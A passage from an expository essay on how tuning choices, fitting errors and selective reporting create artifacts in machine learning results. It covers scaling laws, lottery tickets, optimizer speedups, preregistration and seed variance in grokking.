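After all these corrections, the results still follow a power law, but with an exponent below 0.73. The steeper exponent is an artifact of the training setup, although no single change removes it in the larger experiments. Porian and colleagues note that scale alone would shrink each of the errors, because the last layer becomes a negligible part of the model and any fixed warmup eventually becomes short relative to the training run. The 2020 law was therefore least reliable where its fit depended on the smallest models.

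### Checks on the Chinchilla result

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated their exponent in three ways. Taking the lowest loss from whole training curves gave 0.50, and comparing model sizes at fixed budgets gave 0.49. Their third method fitted all the final losses at once with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where the exponent for model size is β/(α + β). This gave 0.46, which looks close, but at the scale of Chinchilla itself it implied about 70 tokens per parameter instead of the 20 they had used.

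Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph and repeated the fit. They got an exponent of 0.51 and a ratio of about 20. The original fitting program had averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the numbers so small that the optimizer stopped too early. This also explains why the original confidence interval for the exponent was so narrow, at 0.454 to 0.455. An interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and the original team had a little over 400.

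Rounding added another error. The published paper gives β as 0.28, although the fitted value was 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, the rounded value overstates the last term of the formula by 13%, and the error grows with the amount of data.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* that the parameter counts in the 2022 Chinchilla paper differ from those a standard formula gives for the listed architectures. The mismatch affects all 50 models and reaches 15.2%. Refitting the scaling law with three versions of the counts made no meaningful difference, and the compute-optimal ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter.

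They then distorted the parameter counts on purpose. Multiplying them all by the same factor left α almost unchanged. Adding or subtracting a constant changed α, because the constant is a larger share of a small model's count. Subtracting about 40 million parameters from every model, when the smallest had 42 million, lowered α to 0.20, and adding 40 million raised it to 0.48. With β at about 0.37, the exponent for model size would be about 0.65 after the subtraction and 0.43 after the addition. Subtracting a constant resembles leaving out the vocabulary parameters, and it moves the exponent toward the 2020 value.

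Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that practitioners can still rely on Chinchilla. Their tests support this for parameter counts, but the tests reused the original losses, so they could not have detected a badly chosen warmup or batch size.

The method of comparing models at fixed budgets has a similar weakness. Researchers train several sizes at each budget, fit a parabola to the losses and take its lowest point as the best size. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, simulated this without any noise. The exponent was exactly right when they centered the tested range on three times the best number of tokens at every budget, but wrong when the center drifted from the best number at the lowest budget to three times the best number at the highest. They also applied the method to published data from Meta's Llama 3, and its estimate of the best number of tokens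 was about 60% higher than the estimate from a direct fit of the loss formula. They put the cost of that difference at 6.5% of the training budget, or $1.4 million.

Predictions of the loss itself are much less certain than the agreement on 0.50 might suggest. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, and searched for alternative constants that fit at least as well as those from the standard procedure. When they extended these fits to 300 times the largest compute in each set, the estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 in one dataset and 146 in another. Part of this spread comes from imperfect optimization, which a better search can reduce. Predictions also depend on the formula, and an alternative proposed in *Skaling* (2026) mostly extrapolates better than Chinchilla's.

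## Hand-picked learning rates in lottery tickets and optimizer rankings

A badly tuned setting can reverse a comparison, just as it can steepen a scaling law. Using one learning rate for two networks, or tuning one optimizer more carefully than the other, can determine which looks better. This happened in research on lottery tickets, which are small subnetworks that supposedly train as well as the networks they come from. Uneven tuning also underlies many claims that a new optimizer trains language models up to twice as fast as AdamW.

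### Finding a winning ticket

Pruning can often remove 90% of a trained network's weights without hurting its accuracy. Training such a sparse network from scratch usually gives worse results. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, argued that sparse networks can train well if they start from the right weights.

They gave a network random initial weights, saved a copy, and trained it. They then removed the weights closest to zero, typically 20% of the total, reset the rest to their saved initial values, and trained the smaller network. Each further round removes 20% of the remaining weights, so about 21% are left after seven rounds and 11% after ten.

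The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a randomly initialized network contains a subnetwork that, trained alone from its original initial weights, can match the full network's test accuracy in no more updates than the full network needs. Frankle and Carbin called such a subnetwork a winning ticket. To check that the initial weights mattered, they also trained each ticket's structure from new random weights.

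In a fully connected network with 266,000 weights, trained on MNIST digits, a ticket that kept 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. The same structure trained from new random weights took 2.5 times as long as the ticket and was half a percentage point less accurate. In small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, tickets beat the full network's accuracy by up to 3.5 percentage points.

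Those networks used Adam with learning rates of about 0.001 or less. On two deeper networks, which used SGD with momentum, the procedure found no winning tickets at the standard learning rate of 0.1. At 0.01 it found them in a 20-layer ResNet, but the best ticket reached 89.5% accuracy, while the full network reached 90.5% at 0.1. Adding warmup also let the procedure find winning tickets. Frankle and Carbin reported these results and left the reason for future work.

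### The advantage at two learning rates

In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) tested the role of the initial weights directly. They pruned a VGG-16 and a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in a single round and retrained each sparse network from its original initial weights and from new random ones. The table gives the mean test accuracy (%) over five runs.

| Network, weights removed | Rate 0.1, original weights | Rate 0.1, new weights | Rate 0.01, original weights | Rate 0.01, new weights |
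|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, 80% | 93.74 | 93.72 | 92.75 | 92.07 |
| VGG-16, 95% | 93.18 | 93.05 | 92.58 | 91.83 |
| ResNet-50, 80% | 91.83 | 91.69 | 90.92 | 89.71 |
| ResNet-50, 95% | 88.75 | 88.59 | 87.76 | 87.20 |

At a learning rate of 0.01, the original weights beat new random weights by 0.6 to 1.2 points. At 0.1, the advantage is at most 0.16 points, which is within the variation between runs. In every row, new random weights at 0.1 beat the original weights at 0.01. The "winning" initialization therefore helps only at the learning rate that is worse for both initializations.

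Liu and colleagues suggest that a small learning rate leaves the final weights close to their initial values, so the initialization matters more. When they removed whole channels instead of individual weights, the original initialization made no difference at either learning rate.

Frankle and Carbin replied that initialization matters only in very sparse networks. Using warmup, they found tickets that kept as little as 1.5% of a VGG-19's weights, and these sparse networks did much worse when restarted from new random weights. The two results are compatible because Liu and colleagues removed at most 95% of the weights and did not use warmup.

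Training length also matters. In *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets*, Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2021) tested the same 20-layer ResNet with a learning rate of 0.005. After 78 epochs, the full network reached 88.0% accuracy, the ticket 87.1%, and the ticket's structure with new random weights 80.3%. After 160 epochs, the figures were 89.6%, 87.4% and 82.9%. Longer training widened the gap between the full network and the ticket from 0.9 to 2.2 points, too much to call it a match, but the original weights were still 4.5 points better than new ones. At a learning rate of 0.1, that advantage disappeared too, while the full network reached 92.3%.

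Ma and colleagues proposed a stricter definition of a winning ticket. The ticket must match the full network trained for long enough at a good learning rate. It must also clearly beat both the same structure with new random weights and a small dense network with the same number of weights. No existing method found a ticket that met all these conditions.

### Rewinding to an early step instead of the start

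The main reply came from Frankle's own group. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) first confirmed that the procedure fails in standard settings. The table gives test accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 after they reset the weights to their initial values.

| Network | Learning rate | Weights kept | Full network | Ticket | Ticket's structure, new weights |
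|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.1 | 16.8% | 91.7 | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.01 | 8.6% | 88.8 | 89.0 | 84.7 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.03, warmup | 8.6% | 89.7 | 89.6 | 85.6 |
| VGG-16 | 0.1 | 1.5% | 93.7 | 90.9 | 91.0 |
| VGG-16 | 0.01 | 5.5% | 91.7 | 91.6 | 90.2 |
| VGG-16 | 0.1, warmup | 1.5% | 93.4 | 93.2 | 90.7 |

They then kept the standard learning rate but rewound the surviving weights to their values from a short way into training, instead of their initial values. Subnetworks of the ResNet-20 matched the full network when rewound to update 500, less than 1% of the way through training. The VGG-16 required rewinding to update 1,000, and a ResNet-50 on the much larger ImageNet dataset to about epoch 5 of 90.

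To explain why, they trained two copies of a subnetwork from the same weights but with the data in different orders. If W₁ and W₂ are the final weights, they measured the error of the blended network

αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂

for values of α between 0 and 1. They called the subnetwork stable if the error along this line rose less than 2 points above the average of its two ends. At the sparsest levels, subnetworks matched the full network only when they were stable. Lower learning rates and warmup made them stable from the start, while at the standard rate they became stable only after some training. This fits the pattern well, although it doesn't establish that instability causes the lower accuracy.

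Rewinding makes the method work but changes the claim, because a network that has trained for 500 updates no longer has random weights. Frankle and colleagues dropped the term "winning ticket" for subnetworks found this way. In an earlier version of the work, *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019), they called the original learning-rate changes "brittle" and without principled justification.

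The general claim that a deep network's original initial weights have special value is an artifact of low learning rates, at least early in training. The claim does hold for the small MNIST network at the usual settings. The procedure's failure also doesn't prove that larger networks contain no winning tickets, because another method might find them. Jeffares and van der Schaar think that theory and experiments together strongly support the hypothesis, but they see little practical use for it. Finding a ticket takes far more computation than training the full network once, because removing about 90% of the weights takes 11 rounds.

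Frankle came to a similar view. In a 2023 interview that Jeffares and van der Schaar quote, he said, "I really don't think people should be working on lottery tickets", but added that the original lottery ticket paper still held lessons for how to do science.

### How a weak baseline creates a speedup

Papers on new optimizers usually report a speedup over AdamW, defined as the number of tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss divided by the number the new optimizer needs. Many report 1.4 to 2. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026, first released in 2025) found that much of this speedup comes from poorly tuned AdamW baselines.

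Several of the papers took their AdamW settings from the GPT-3 recipe. For a model with about 100 million parameters, tuning only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimizer that doubles the speed of the untuned baseline may therefore be no better than AdamW with a good learning rate.

Small errors in loss turn into large speedups because loss falls slowly as data increases. Suppose the data-dependent part of the loss is 0.2 and shrinks as D^−0.37, where D is the number of tokens. If a poor learning rate adds 0.05 to AdamW's loss, AdamW needs about 2.2 times as many tokens to make up the difference.

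Wen and colleagues compared 11 optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They trained on one, two, four and eight times the Chinchilla amount of 20 tokens per parameter. They tuned every optimizer in six settings, with models of up to about 500 million parameters, by varying one hyperparameter at a time, keeping the best value, and repeating this until no single change helped. They then refined the hyperparameters whose best values depended on scale and picked out the most promising optimizers. Full sweeps on the largest model would have taken too much compute, so they extrapolated its best values from the smaller models.

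This search can miss an improvement that requires changing two settings together, but it is much fairer to the optimizers than using the same values for all of them. Lion, which updates each weight separately as AdamW does, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, while AdamW worked best with about 0.1, so any shared value would have put at least one of them at a disadvantage.

No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned baseline. Those that adjust each weight separately were, on average, less than 1.2 times as fast. The best ones multiply the gradient by matrices, as Muon and SOAP do, and were about 1.3 times as fast on models below 520 million parameters. At 1.2 billion parameters and eight times the Chinchilla amount of data, their speedup fell to about 1.1. These speedups are measured in tokens rather than time. A good implementation keeps the extra computation per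 update below 10%, but an overhead near that limit would cancel a speedup of 1.1.

Rankings also changed during training. Loss curves sometimes crossed more than once as the learning rate decayed, so the optimizer that led at an intermediate checkpoint could fall behind by the end. Rankings also depended on the amount of data. Muon led on the shorter runs, but SOAP and Kron, another matrix-based method, overtook it at eight times the Chinchilla amount.

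Even carefully tuned benchmarks can rank optimizers differently. A benchmark by Semenov and colleagues, from about the same time, ranked two variants of AdamW above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the difference between this ranking and their own to batch size. Semenov and colleagues' most thoroughly tuned runs used batches of 100,000 tokens or fewer, which favor methods that average out noise, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Both rankings could be right for the conditions they were tested in.

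Ranganath (2026) describes the same difficulty across the field in *Navigating LLM Valley*, a survey of optimizers for language models. Papers differ so much in tuning effort, model size and other settings that readers often can't tell whether an optimizer is better or was compared with a weaker baseline.

### A changed method whose gains grow

In June 2026 a follow-up reported larger gains. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, introduced Hyperball, which replaces weight decay for most of a transformer's weight matrices. It keeps the norm of each matrix W fixed at its initial value R:

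W ← R · N(W − ηR · N(u))

Here u is the update that Adam or Muon proposes, η is the learning rate, and N divides a matrix by its norm. The learning rate therefore sets the size of each step relative to the weights, a ratio that weight decay controls only indirectly.

At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball was 20% to 30% faster than AdamW, and the gain grew with training length. Muon with ordinary weight decay was only about 10% faster. The shrinking advantage in the first study may therefore depend on how its runs controlled weight size, rather than being a general property of matrix-based optimizers.

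The reliability of these gains depends on the baselines. The main comparison reused the first study's weight decay settings, so it benefited from the earlier sweeps. The team then fitted a scaling law to AdamW's losses at four amounts of data and used it to calculate how many tokens AdamW would need. However, the new models added a normalization step inside attention, and the reused settings, which were tuned without that step, may no longer be the best. Ordinary Muon gained about 10% in both versions, which is reassuring.

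The evidence outside that comparison is weaker. In a test on a model with 8 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, but the team chose both sets of hyperparameters by hand. On a public benchmark that counts updates, Adam with Hyperball needed 4,875 updates and AdamW needed 5,625, but AdamW was run only once. Hyperball needed the same 3,325 updates as a tuned version of Muon with weight decay, and its loss was only 0.0008 lower.

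### Deeper models that only looked worse

The same mistake can make a larger network look less capable. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on two groups of made-up entities with the same pattern of relationships within each group. Given an entity from one group, the model had to name the entity with the same role in the other group.

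When every model used a learning rate of 0.0001, deeper transformers could do worse at analogy than shallow ones. The deeper models reached high accuracy when the researchers tried several learning rates, and the paper warns that the original pattern can reflect an "optimization artifact" rather than depth interfering with analogy.

Minegishi and colleagues also found that models 128 or 256 units wide learned the task more easily than those 64 or 512 units wide. Their reported sweep covers depth but not width, so the difficulty at 512 units may have the same cause.

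### Why a shared learning rate is not neutral

Using the same learning rate for everything sounds fair, since it holds one more choice fixed. It is fair only if the things under comparison respond to the learning rate in the same way. Take two invented models, A and B, and let x be the number of times the learning rate has doubled from 0.001. Their final losses are

A: 3.00 + 0.05x²

B: 2.95 + 0.05(x − 2)²

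Model A does best at 0.001 and model B at 0.004. With each at its own best rate, B wins by 0.05.

| Shared learning rate | Loss of A | Loss of B | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 3.05 | 3.40 | A wins by 0.35 |
| 0.001 | 3.00 | 3.15 | A wins by 0.15 |
| 0.002 | 3.05 | 3.00 | B wins by 0.05 |
| 0.004 | 3.20 | 2.95 | B wins by 0.25 |
| 0.008 | 3.45 | 3.00 | B wins by 0.45 |

At learning rates below about 0.0017, the worse model looks better, and above 0.002 the better model's lead is exaggerated. The comparison gives the true difference only at 0.002, where a poor rate hurts both models equally, and a researcher can't find that point without sweeping the learning rate for both. More seeds would not help, because they reduce random variation but not this bias.

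The best learning rate can easily differ by this much in practice. In the Hyperball study, it varied between transformers with 4 and 512 layers by a factor of about 3 for AdamW and about 4 for Muon with weight decay. With Hyperball, it varied by a factor of only about 1.4, a single step in the sweep, so a shared rate would do much less harm.

The lottery ticket results for ResNet-20 follow the same pattern. Reducing the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the full network's accuracy by 2.9 points, but the ticket scored slightly higher at 0.01, even with about half as many weights. The two appear to match when both use 0.01, but when each uses its best setting in the table, the full network reaches 91.7% and the ticket 89.6%. For VGG-16, the best settings give 93.7% and 93.2%, so a ticket with 1.5% of the weights comes within half a point of the full network even in this fairer comparison.

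## How researchers' choices inflate findings, and what preregistration can do

A researcher who tunes every model fairly still decides what to measure, when to stop training and which result to report. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) called such decisions "researcher degrees of freedom" in *False-Positive Psychology*. When researchers make these decisions after seeing the results, they can mistake noise for a finding.

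To show how easily this happens, the three researchers had 20 students listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track. After adjusting for the ages of the students' fathers, they found that those who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others, with a p-value of 0.04. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the song has no effect, and by convention a value below 0.05 counts as significant. The data were real and the statistical method was legitimate, but they had p-hacked, which means running many analyses and reporting the ones that come out significant.

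They also simulated experiments with no real effect, where 5% should give a false positive. Choosing between two related outcome measures, or their average, raised the rate to 9.5%. Adding ten participants per group whenever the first test was not significant gave a rate of 7.7% on its own. Combining four such choices raised the rate to 61%.

Researchers can inflate findings without bad intent. Simmons and colleagues blamed the ambiguity of the choices and the wish for a significant result. In about 30 psychology articles, they found cutoffs for a "too slow" reaction that ranged from one second to five, all of which are defensible.

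In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) argue that the problem arises even when a researcher runs only one analysis. One of their examples is a study reporting that women wear red or pink more often at peak fertility. A pattern in pink alone would also have fit the theory, and the researchers could then have reported that instead. A p-value is calculated as if the analysis would have been the same whatever the data looked like. If different data would have led to a different analysis, the p-value is too low, even though the researcher ran only one test and may not have noticed making a choice.

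The same can happen in a training experiment. Suppose a network's test accuracy jumps late in training and levels off at 97%. The researcher defines grokking as passing 95%, which seems reasonable. If the accuracy had leveled off at 99.8%, a threshold of 99% would have seemed just as reasonable.

### How much selection inflates a result

Take 20 independent tests of effects that don't exist, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one is

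1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Selection also inflates measured effect sizes. If ten runs differ only by normally distributed noise, the best of them is on average about 1.54 standard deviations better than the mean. In the weight decay sweep described earlier, grokking at a weight decay of 1.0 took about 13,300 updates, with a standard deviation of at least 2,600 across seeds. The fastest of ten such runs would typically take about 9,300. A researcher who compared that run with an average run could report a 30% speedup from a change that had no effect.

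Giving both methods the same number of tries removes this bias if their results are equally noisy. If a new method gets ten tries and the baseline gets three, the new method still gains an advantage of about 0.7 standard deviations, which makes a weak baseline look even weaker.

Tries are rarely independent, and positive correlation between them reduces both effects. The two outcome measures and their average in the psychology simulation would have given a false positive rate of 14.3% if the three tests had been independent, instead of 9.5%. For 20 one-sided tests whose results all have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the 64% falls to about 34%. The advantage of the best of ten runs shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between runs, so at 0.5 it is about 1.1 standard deviations. (Negative correlation can push the chance of a false positive above 64%.)

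Correlation doesn't change the average number of false positives, which is still 20 × 0.05 = 1, but it makes them occur in groups. Three measures taken from the same lucky runs can therefore all seem to confirm a result while providing little more evidence than one. Averaging over more runs also doesn't remove luck that all the runs share, such as an easy split between training and test data.

### Where the choices enter a small training experiment

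Nine choices come up in almost every toy study, and each has affected a result in the cases above.

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Test accuracy rose with each slingshot on modular division but fell sharply on a² + b² |
| Width | The same 12 features formed a circle in narrow networks and opposite pairs in wider ones |
| Data fraction | Using 25% of a table instead of 30% made grokking take five to eight times as long |
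| Weight decay | Grokking took about 13,000 updates at 1.0 and 98,000 at 0.1 |
| Stopping time | A limit of 150,000 updates may explain an apparent boundary below which networks don't grok |
| Metric | Test accuracy stayed flat while test loss changed a great deal |
| Threshold | The tolerance for a "correct" number changes the apparent delay before grokking |
| Axis scale | A rise lasting 900,000 updates looks sudden on a logarithmic axis |
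| Run shown | ReLU networks that differed only in their initial weights did or did not compress |

Even with only two reasonable options for each choice, the experiment has 512 versions. Many of these versions give different results for real reasons, not by chance, so the calculations above don't capture the whole problem. A researcher who picks the data fraction with the longest delay reports a true result and will get it again with new seeds, but would be wrong to present it as typical.

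The choice of metric alone can reverse a conclusion. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to predict how often people will share a social media post. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten shares can be almost 100% accurate, mainly because few posts get that many. With the same data and model specification, a model that predicts the number of shares explains only about 35% of the variation.

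Cheap runs make it easier for researchers to select which results to report. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) compares fields by how much another run costs and how many defensible choices researchers have. Studies of people leave many choices open, but recruiting participants is expensive enough to limit how many of them researchers can try. Ordinary machine learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their test sets and metrics are fixed. Behavioral experiments on AI models are both cheap and flexible, which Vaccaro considers the riskiest combination. Small training experiments seem to belong in the same group.

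Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate toward it. Across 2,430 versions of the experiment, the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could pick three models that agree and present them as a robustness check.

Because these runs take little compute, researchers also lack the usual excuse for selective reporting. A psychologist can't repeat a study under hundreds of combinations of choices, but one of the grokking studies above covered 384 configurations. Researchers who can search through that many runs can also publish them all and repeat the chosen one with new seeds.

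### Proposals before results

Preregistration means fixing the hypotheses, methods and criteria in a dated document before running the experiment. The 2011 paper asked researchers only to disclose what they did. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) advocated preregistration because it lets researchers prove that they planned the key analyses in advance. The form on their website, AsPredicted, has eight questions, including ones about the main measure, the exact analyses, the rules for excluding data and the sample size. The plan can state a question and exactly how the researcher will answer it, without predicting a result.

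A preregistration plan for a grokking experiment could fix the task, the network, the seeds, the training step at which every run ends, and the accuracy that counts as generalizing. It should also specify how to count runs that diverge or never grok.

Machine learning researchers tried a stricter form of preregistration at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, in December 2020. As Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020) explain in *The pre-registration experiment*, authors submitted papers with an experimental protocol but no results, and ran the experiments after acceptance. Reviewers had to judge the argument and the design because they had no results to compare. The proceedings, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020), contain 23 papers.

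Albanie, Henriques and colleagues called this pilot successful in *The pre-registration workshop* and repeated it in 2021. According to the organizers' site, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, proposals could be five pages long, and results were due the following spring. A second review would check that teams had made a good-faith attempt to carry out their plans. The organizers accepted ten proposals, but the dblp bibliography's *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021* (2021) lists only three full papers. Submitting results to the proceedings was optional, so the other teams may have published elsewhere or dropped the work. Three papers is a disappointing yield for a format meant to get negative results published, though the list of proposals does show which seven have no full paper in the proceedings.

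Hofman and colleagues later designed a two-stage template for predictive modeling. Before training, the researcher records the question, the data, the metrics and the baselines. Before opening the test set, the researcher records the final model, its seeds and hyperparameters, any earlier access to the test data, and any changes to the first plan. Two stages suit machine learning better than a single form because researchers can't specify the final model until they have tuned it.

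They tried the template with six PhD students, who had to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several needed reminders to commit to definite choices. When asked what they would do if test accuracy was lower than expected, three described steps that would reuse the test data. The template alone therefore doesn't work for people who don't see the reason for it.

### Registrations in 2025 and 2026

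*Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, notes that AI venues don't require preregistration and proposes that they should, while acknowledging that it can add stress and lengthen projects. Some researchers preregister voluntarily. The example closest to toy training experiments is *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), which studies which rules survive a language model's pretraining. It lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score, including a failed pilot. The researchers also trained networks on three more seeds and set the results aside unread for a later replication.

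*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) used software to enforce its preregistered plan. The program would not run any experiment if the protocol differed from the committed version. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) sealed its test sets and opened each one once, with a script frozen beforehand. *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026) registered the thresholds for each decision in advance and registered its follow-up experiments separately.

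These safeguards show that the plan didn't change, but they can't show whether someone ran the experiment before writing the plan. When runs take little time and compute, a researcher can try many versions and then preregister the one that worked best. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) acknowledges a related weakness, that only a private repository records when its plan was frozen. A public registry would establish the date, but it couldn't rule out earlier runs either. Researchers who use Vaccaro's template are supposed to give the full history of their pilot tests, but a dishonest researcher could invent one.

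*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a neater solution for studies that use language models. The researcher registers the analysis and a rule for choosing a model that doesn't exist yet, then runs the analysis when a model that fits the rule comes out, so nobody can have tried it on that model in advance. Toy experiments have no exact equivalent, but a random seed drawn from a public lottery after registration would serve a similar purpose.

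### Objections to preregistration

Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, presumably because anyone who doubts the result can rerun it. But rerunning the published code reproduces only the version that the researcher chose to publish, not the alternatives that failed. Vaccaro seems right that something else has to restrain researchers' search through those alternatives now that cost no longer does.

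A more serious worry is that preregistration could limit exploration, which is where surprising phenomena come from. Gelman and Loken say they could never have formulated their own most important hypotheses in advance, and they don't want preregistration to become a straitjacket. They suggest exploring freely and then registering a replication. They describe a team that found a large, significant link between political attitudes and perception, then repeated the study with a fixed plan and a large new sample. The replication had a 99% chance of success if the first estimate was right, but it failed, with a p-value of 0.59.

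Toy experiments are well suited to this because running them again with new seeds takes little compute. The researcher who found a 30% speedup could freeze the code and the criteria, train ten new networks under each setting, and compare the averages. If the change did nothing, most of the speedup would disappear.

Explanations, like effects, need to be tested with predictions made in advance. Jeffares and van der Schaar, who recommend preregistration for research on deep learning phenomena, offer a deliberately absurd explanation of grokking and double descent based on the number of primes among a network's rounded parameters. The count tracks test performance in both cases, so the theory fits the data it came from, and only testing a prediction on new data can show that it is wrong.

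Researchers also depart from their plans, sometimes for good reasons. One of the PhD students decided during training that a different way of filling in missing answers would be better, but kept the registered one. The student could have switched, since the template has a field for changes. The plan for *Readable Is Not Steerable* was amended seven minutes after registration, when two short trial runs had finished but before any evaluation. A dated change does little harm because readers can judge it. Researchers can also write the decision rule in advance, such as continuing training for another 100,000 updates if fewer than half of the runs have grokked.

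For artifacts, the most important objection to preregistration is that a study registered with one setting still tests only that setting. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, compare a study to a tree of decisions, in which a registered plan covers a single leaf. They suggest registering the range of hyperparameters or the tuning method instead of one value. Vaccaro would let researchers register a multiverse analysis, with a rule for combining the results.

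Preregistering the original experiments wouldn't have prevented most of the artifacts, because they weren't chance results. Slingshots appeared in all 20 runs of four image networks, and would have appeared again in any registered replication that kept the loss in float32. The compression phase would also have replicated with the same tanh network and 30 bins. A preregistered plan can catch this kind of artifact only if it includes a change of setup, such as a run with the loss in float64, and specifies which outcome would count against the general claim.

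## Repeated seeds, hyperparameter sweeps and multiverse analysis

Whether a small network groks can depend on how many processor threads the computer uses. Yoshiyuki Ootani found this in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (July 2026) by training an 11,856-parameter transformer on modular arithmetic hundreds of times. Ootani measured how often the network grokked, counting a run as a success if its accuracy on held-out examples ever reached 70%.

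Using more threads changes the order in which the computer adds up long sums. The order affects the result in float32, though not in exact arithmetic. Adding 0.00000005 to 1 twice gives exactly 1, because each sum rounds back to 1. Adding the two small numbers to each other first, and then to 1, gives about 1.00000012.

Ootani trained the network on addition modulo 10 with 300 seeds, using one thread and then four, and similarly compared a CPU with a GPU over 100 seeds.

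| Comparison | Seeds | Grokked in the first setting | Grokked in the second | Changed outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thread and 4 threads | 300 | 74 | 81 | 49 |
| CPU and GPU | 100 | 86 | 85 | 19 |

Going from one thread to four lowered the best accuracy from 80% to zero with one seed and raised it from 25% to 100% with another. Yet neither change had a detectable effect on the overall rate. The order of addition therefore acts as noise, unlike softmax collapse, which pushes training in a consistent direction.

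### Pairing runs by seed

Both runs with a given seed used the same training examples, batch order and initial weights, so only rounding could make them differ. Pairing runs by seed also makes the comparison of rates more precise, because seeds with the same outcome in both settings add nothing to the difference. Of the 49 seeds whose outcome changed, 28 grokked only with four threads and 21 only with one. With 95% confidence, the rate with one thread is between 6.9 points below and 2.2 points above the rate with four. With different seeds in each setting, the margin of error would have been about 7 points instead of 4.6, and matching the paired precision would have taken more than twice as many seeds.

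The number of changed outcomes also shows how much the seed still matters. If a seed's two outcomes were unrelated, about 115 of the 300 would have changed between one thread and four, so 49 means that the seed has a strong influence. Between CPU and GPU, about 25 of the 100 would have changed, and 19 did. Repeating a seed on the other device was therefore only a little more reliable than drawing a new one. (The figure of 19 depends on the definition of success, and ranges from 8 to 23 for thresholds between 60% and 80%.)

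### What ten seeds can establish

Most of Ootani's other comparisons use ten seeds, which give only a rough estimate of a rate. If a share p of n runs succeed, a standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of plausible true rates:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence

Five successes in ten seeds are compatible with any true success rate from 24% to 76%. Nine successes are compatible with rates from 60% to 98%, and zero successes with rates up to 28%. The uncertainty with ten seeds is roughly 15 to 30 points either way, and Ootani treats differences of less than about 30 points as noise. With 300 seeds, the uncertainty falls to about 5 points.

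Ten seeds are still enough to detect a very large difference. With 160 examples of (ab + cd) modulo 10, a single network grokked in none of ten runs. Two networks that shared the same number of examples, one learning multiplication and the other addition, succeeded in all ten. The confidence intervals for the two success rates, 0% to 28% and 72% to 100%, are far apart.

Early observations suggested to Ootani that changing the number of threads cut the success rate from 95% to 55%, that using a GPU cut it from 95% to 45%, and that the network could not learn (ab + cd) modulo 10 at all. The first two effects disappeared across paired seeds.

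Ootani describes all three as seed confounds, but the network's supposed inability to learn came from too little training data. The network failed on all ten seeds when it trained on about 8% of the 10,000 possible inputs, but it grokked on four of ten seeds with 20% and on all ten with 30%. Running more seeds at 8% would only have made the wrong conclusion look better supported.

### Sweeps that map a claim

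A researcher who sweeps over settings to find a good model can keep the best setting and ignore the rest, but one who wants to know where a claim holds also needs the other results, including the failures. Tuning in optimizer comparisons is mostly, and rightly, done to find the best setting.

*Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (Bell, Kampman and colleagues, 2022) compares two searches to show what looking only for the best setting can miss. Both searches tuned two settings of a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, to tell malignant from benign tumors. One concentrated on promising values, and the other on values whose results were most uncertain. Both started from the same sample of configurations and tried 23 more.

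Both searches reached a similar best accuracy, but the first suggested a single good region, while the second found a long plateau on which almost any value of one setting worked if the other changed to match. The plateau matters if the user has a second goal. When Bell and colleagues divided the patients at random into two artificial groups, the difference in outcomes between the groups varied along the plateau, so a user could choose a point where it was small.

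In Ootani's sweep over weight decay, the network grokked in 20% of runs without weight decay, 27% at 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and none at 1.0. Reporting a single setting could therefore make grokking look reliable (at 0.1) or impossible (at 1.0).

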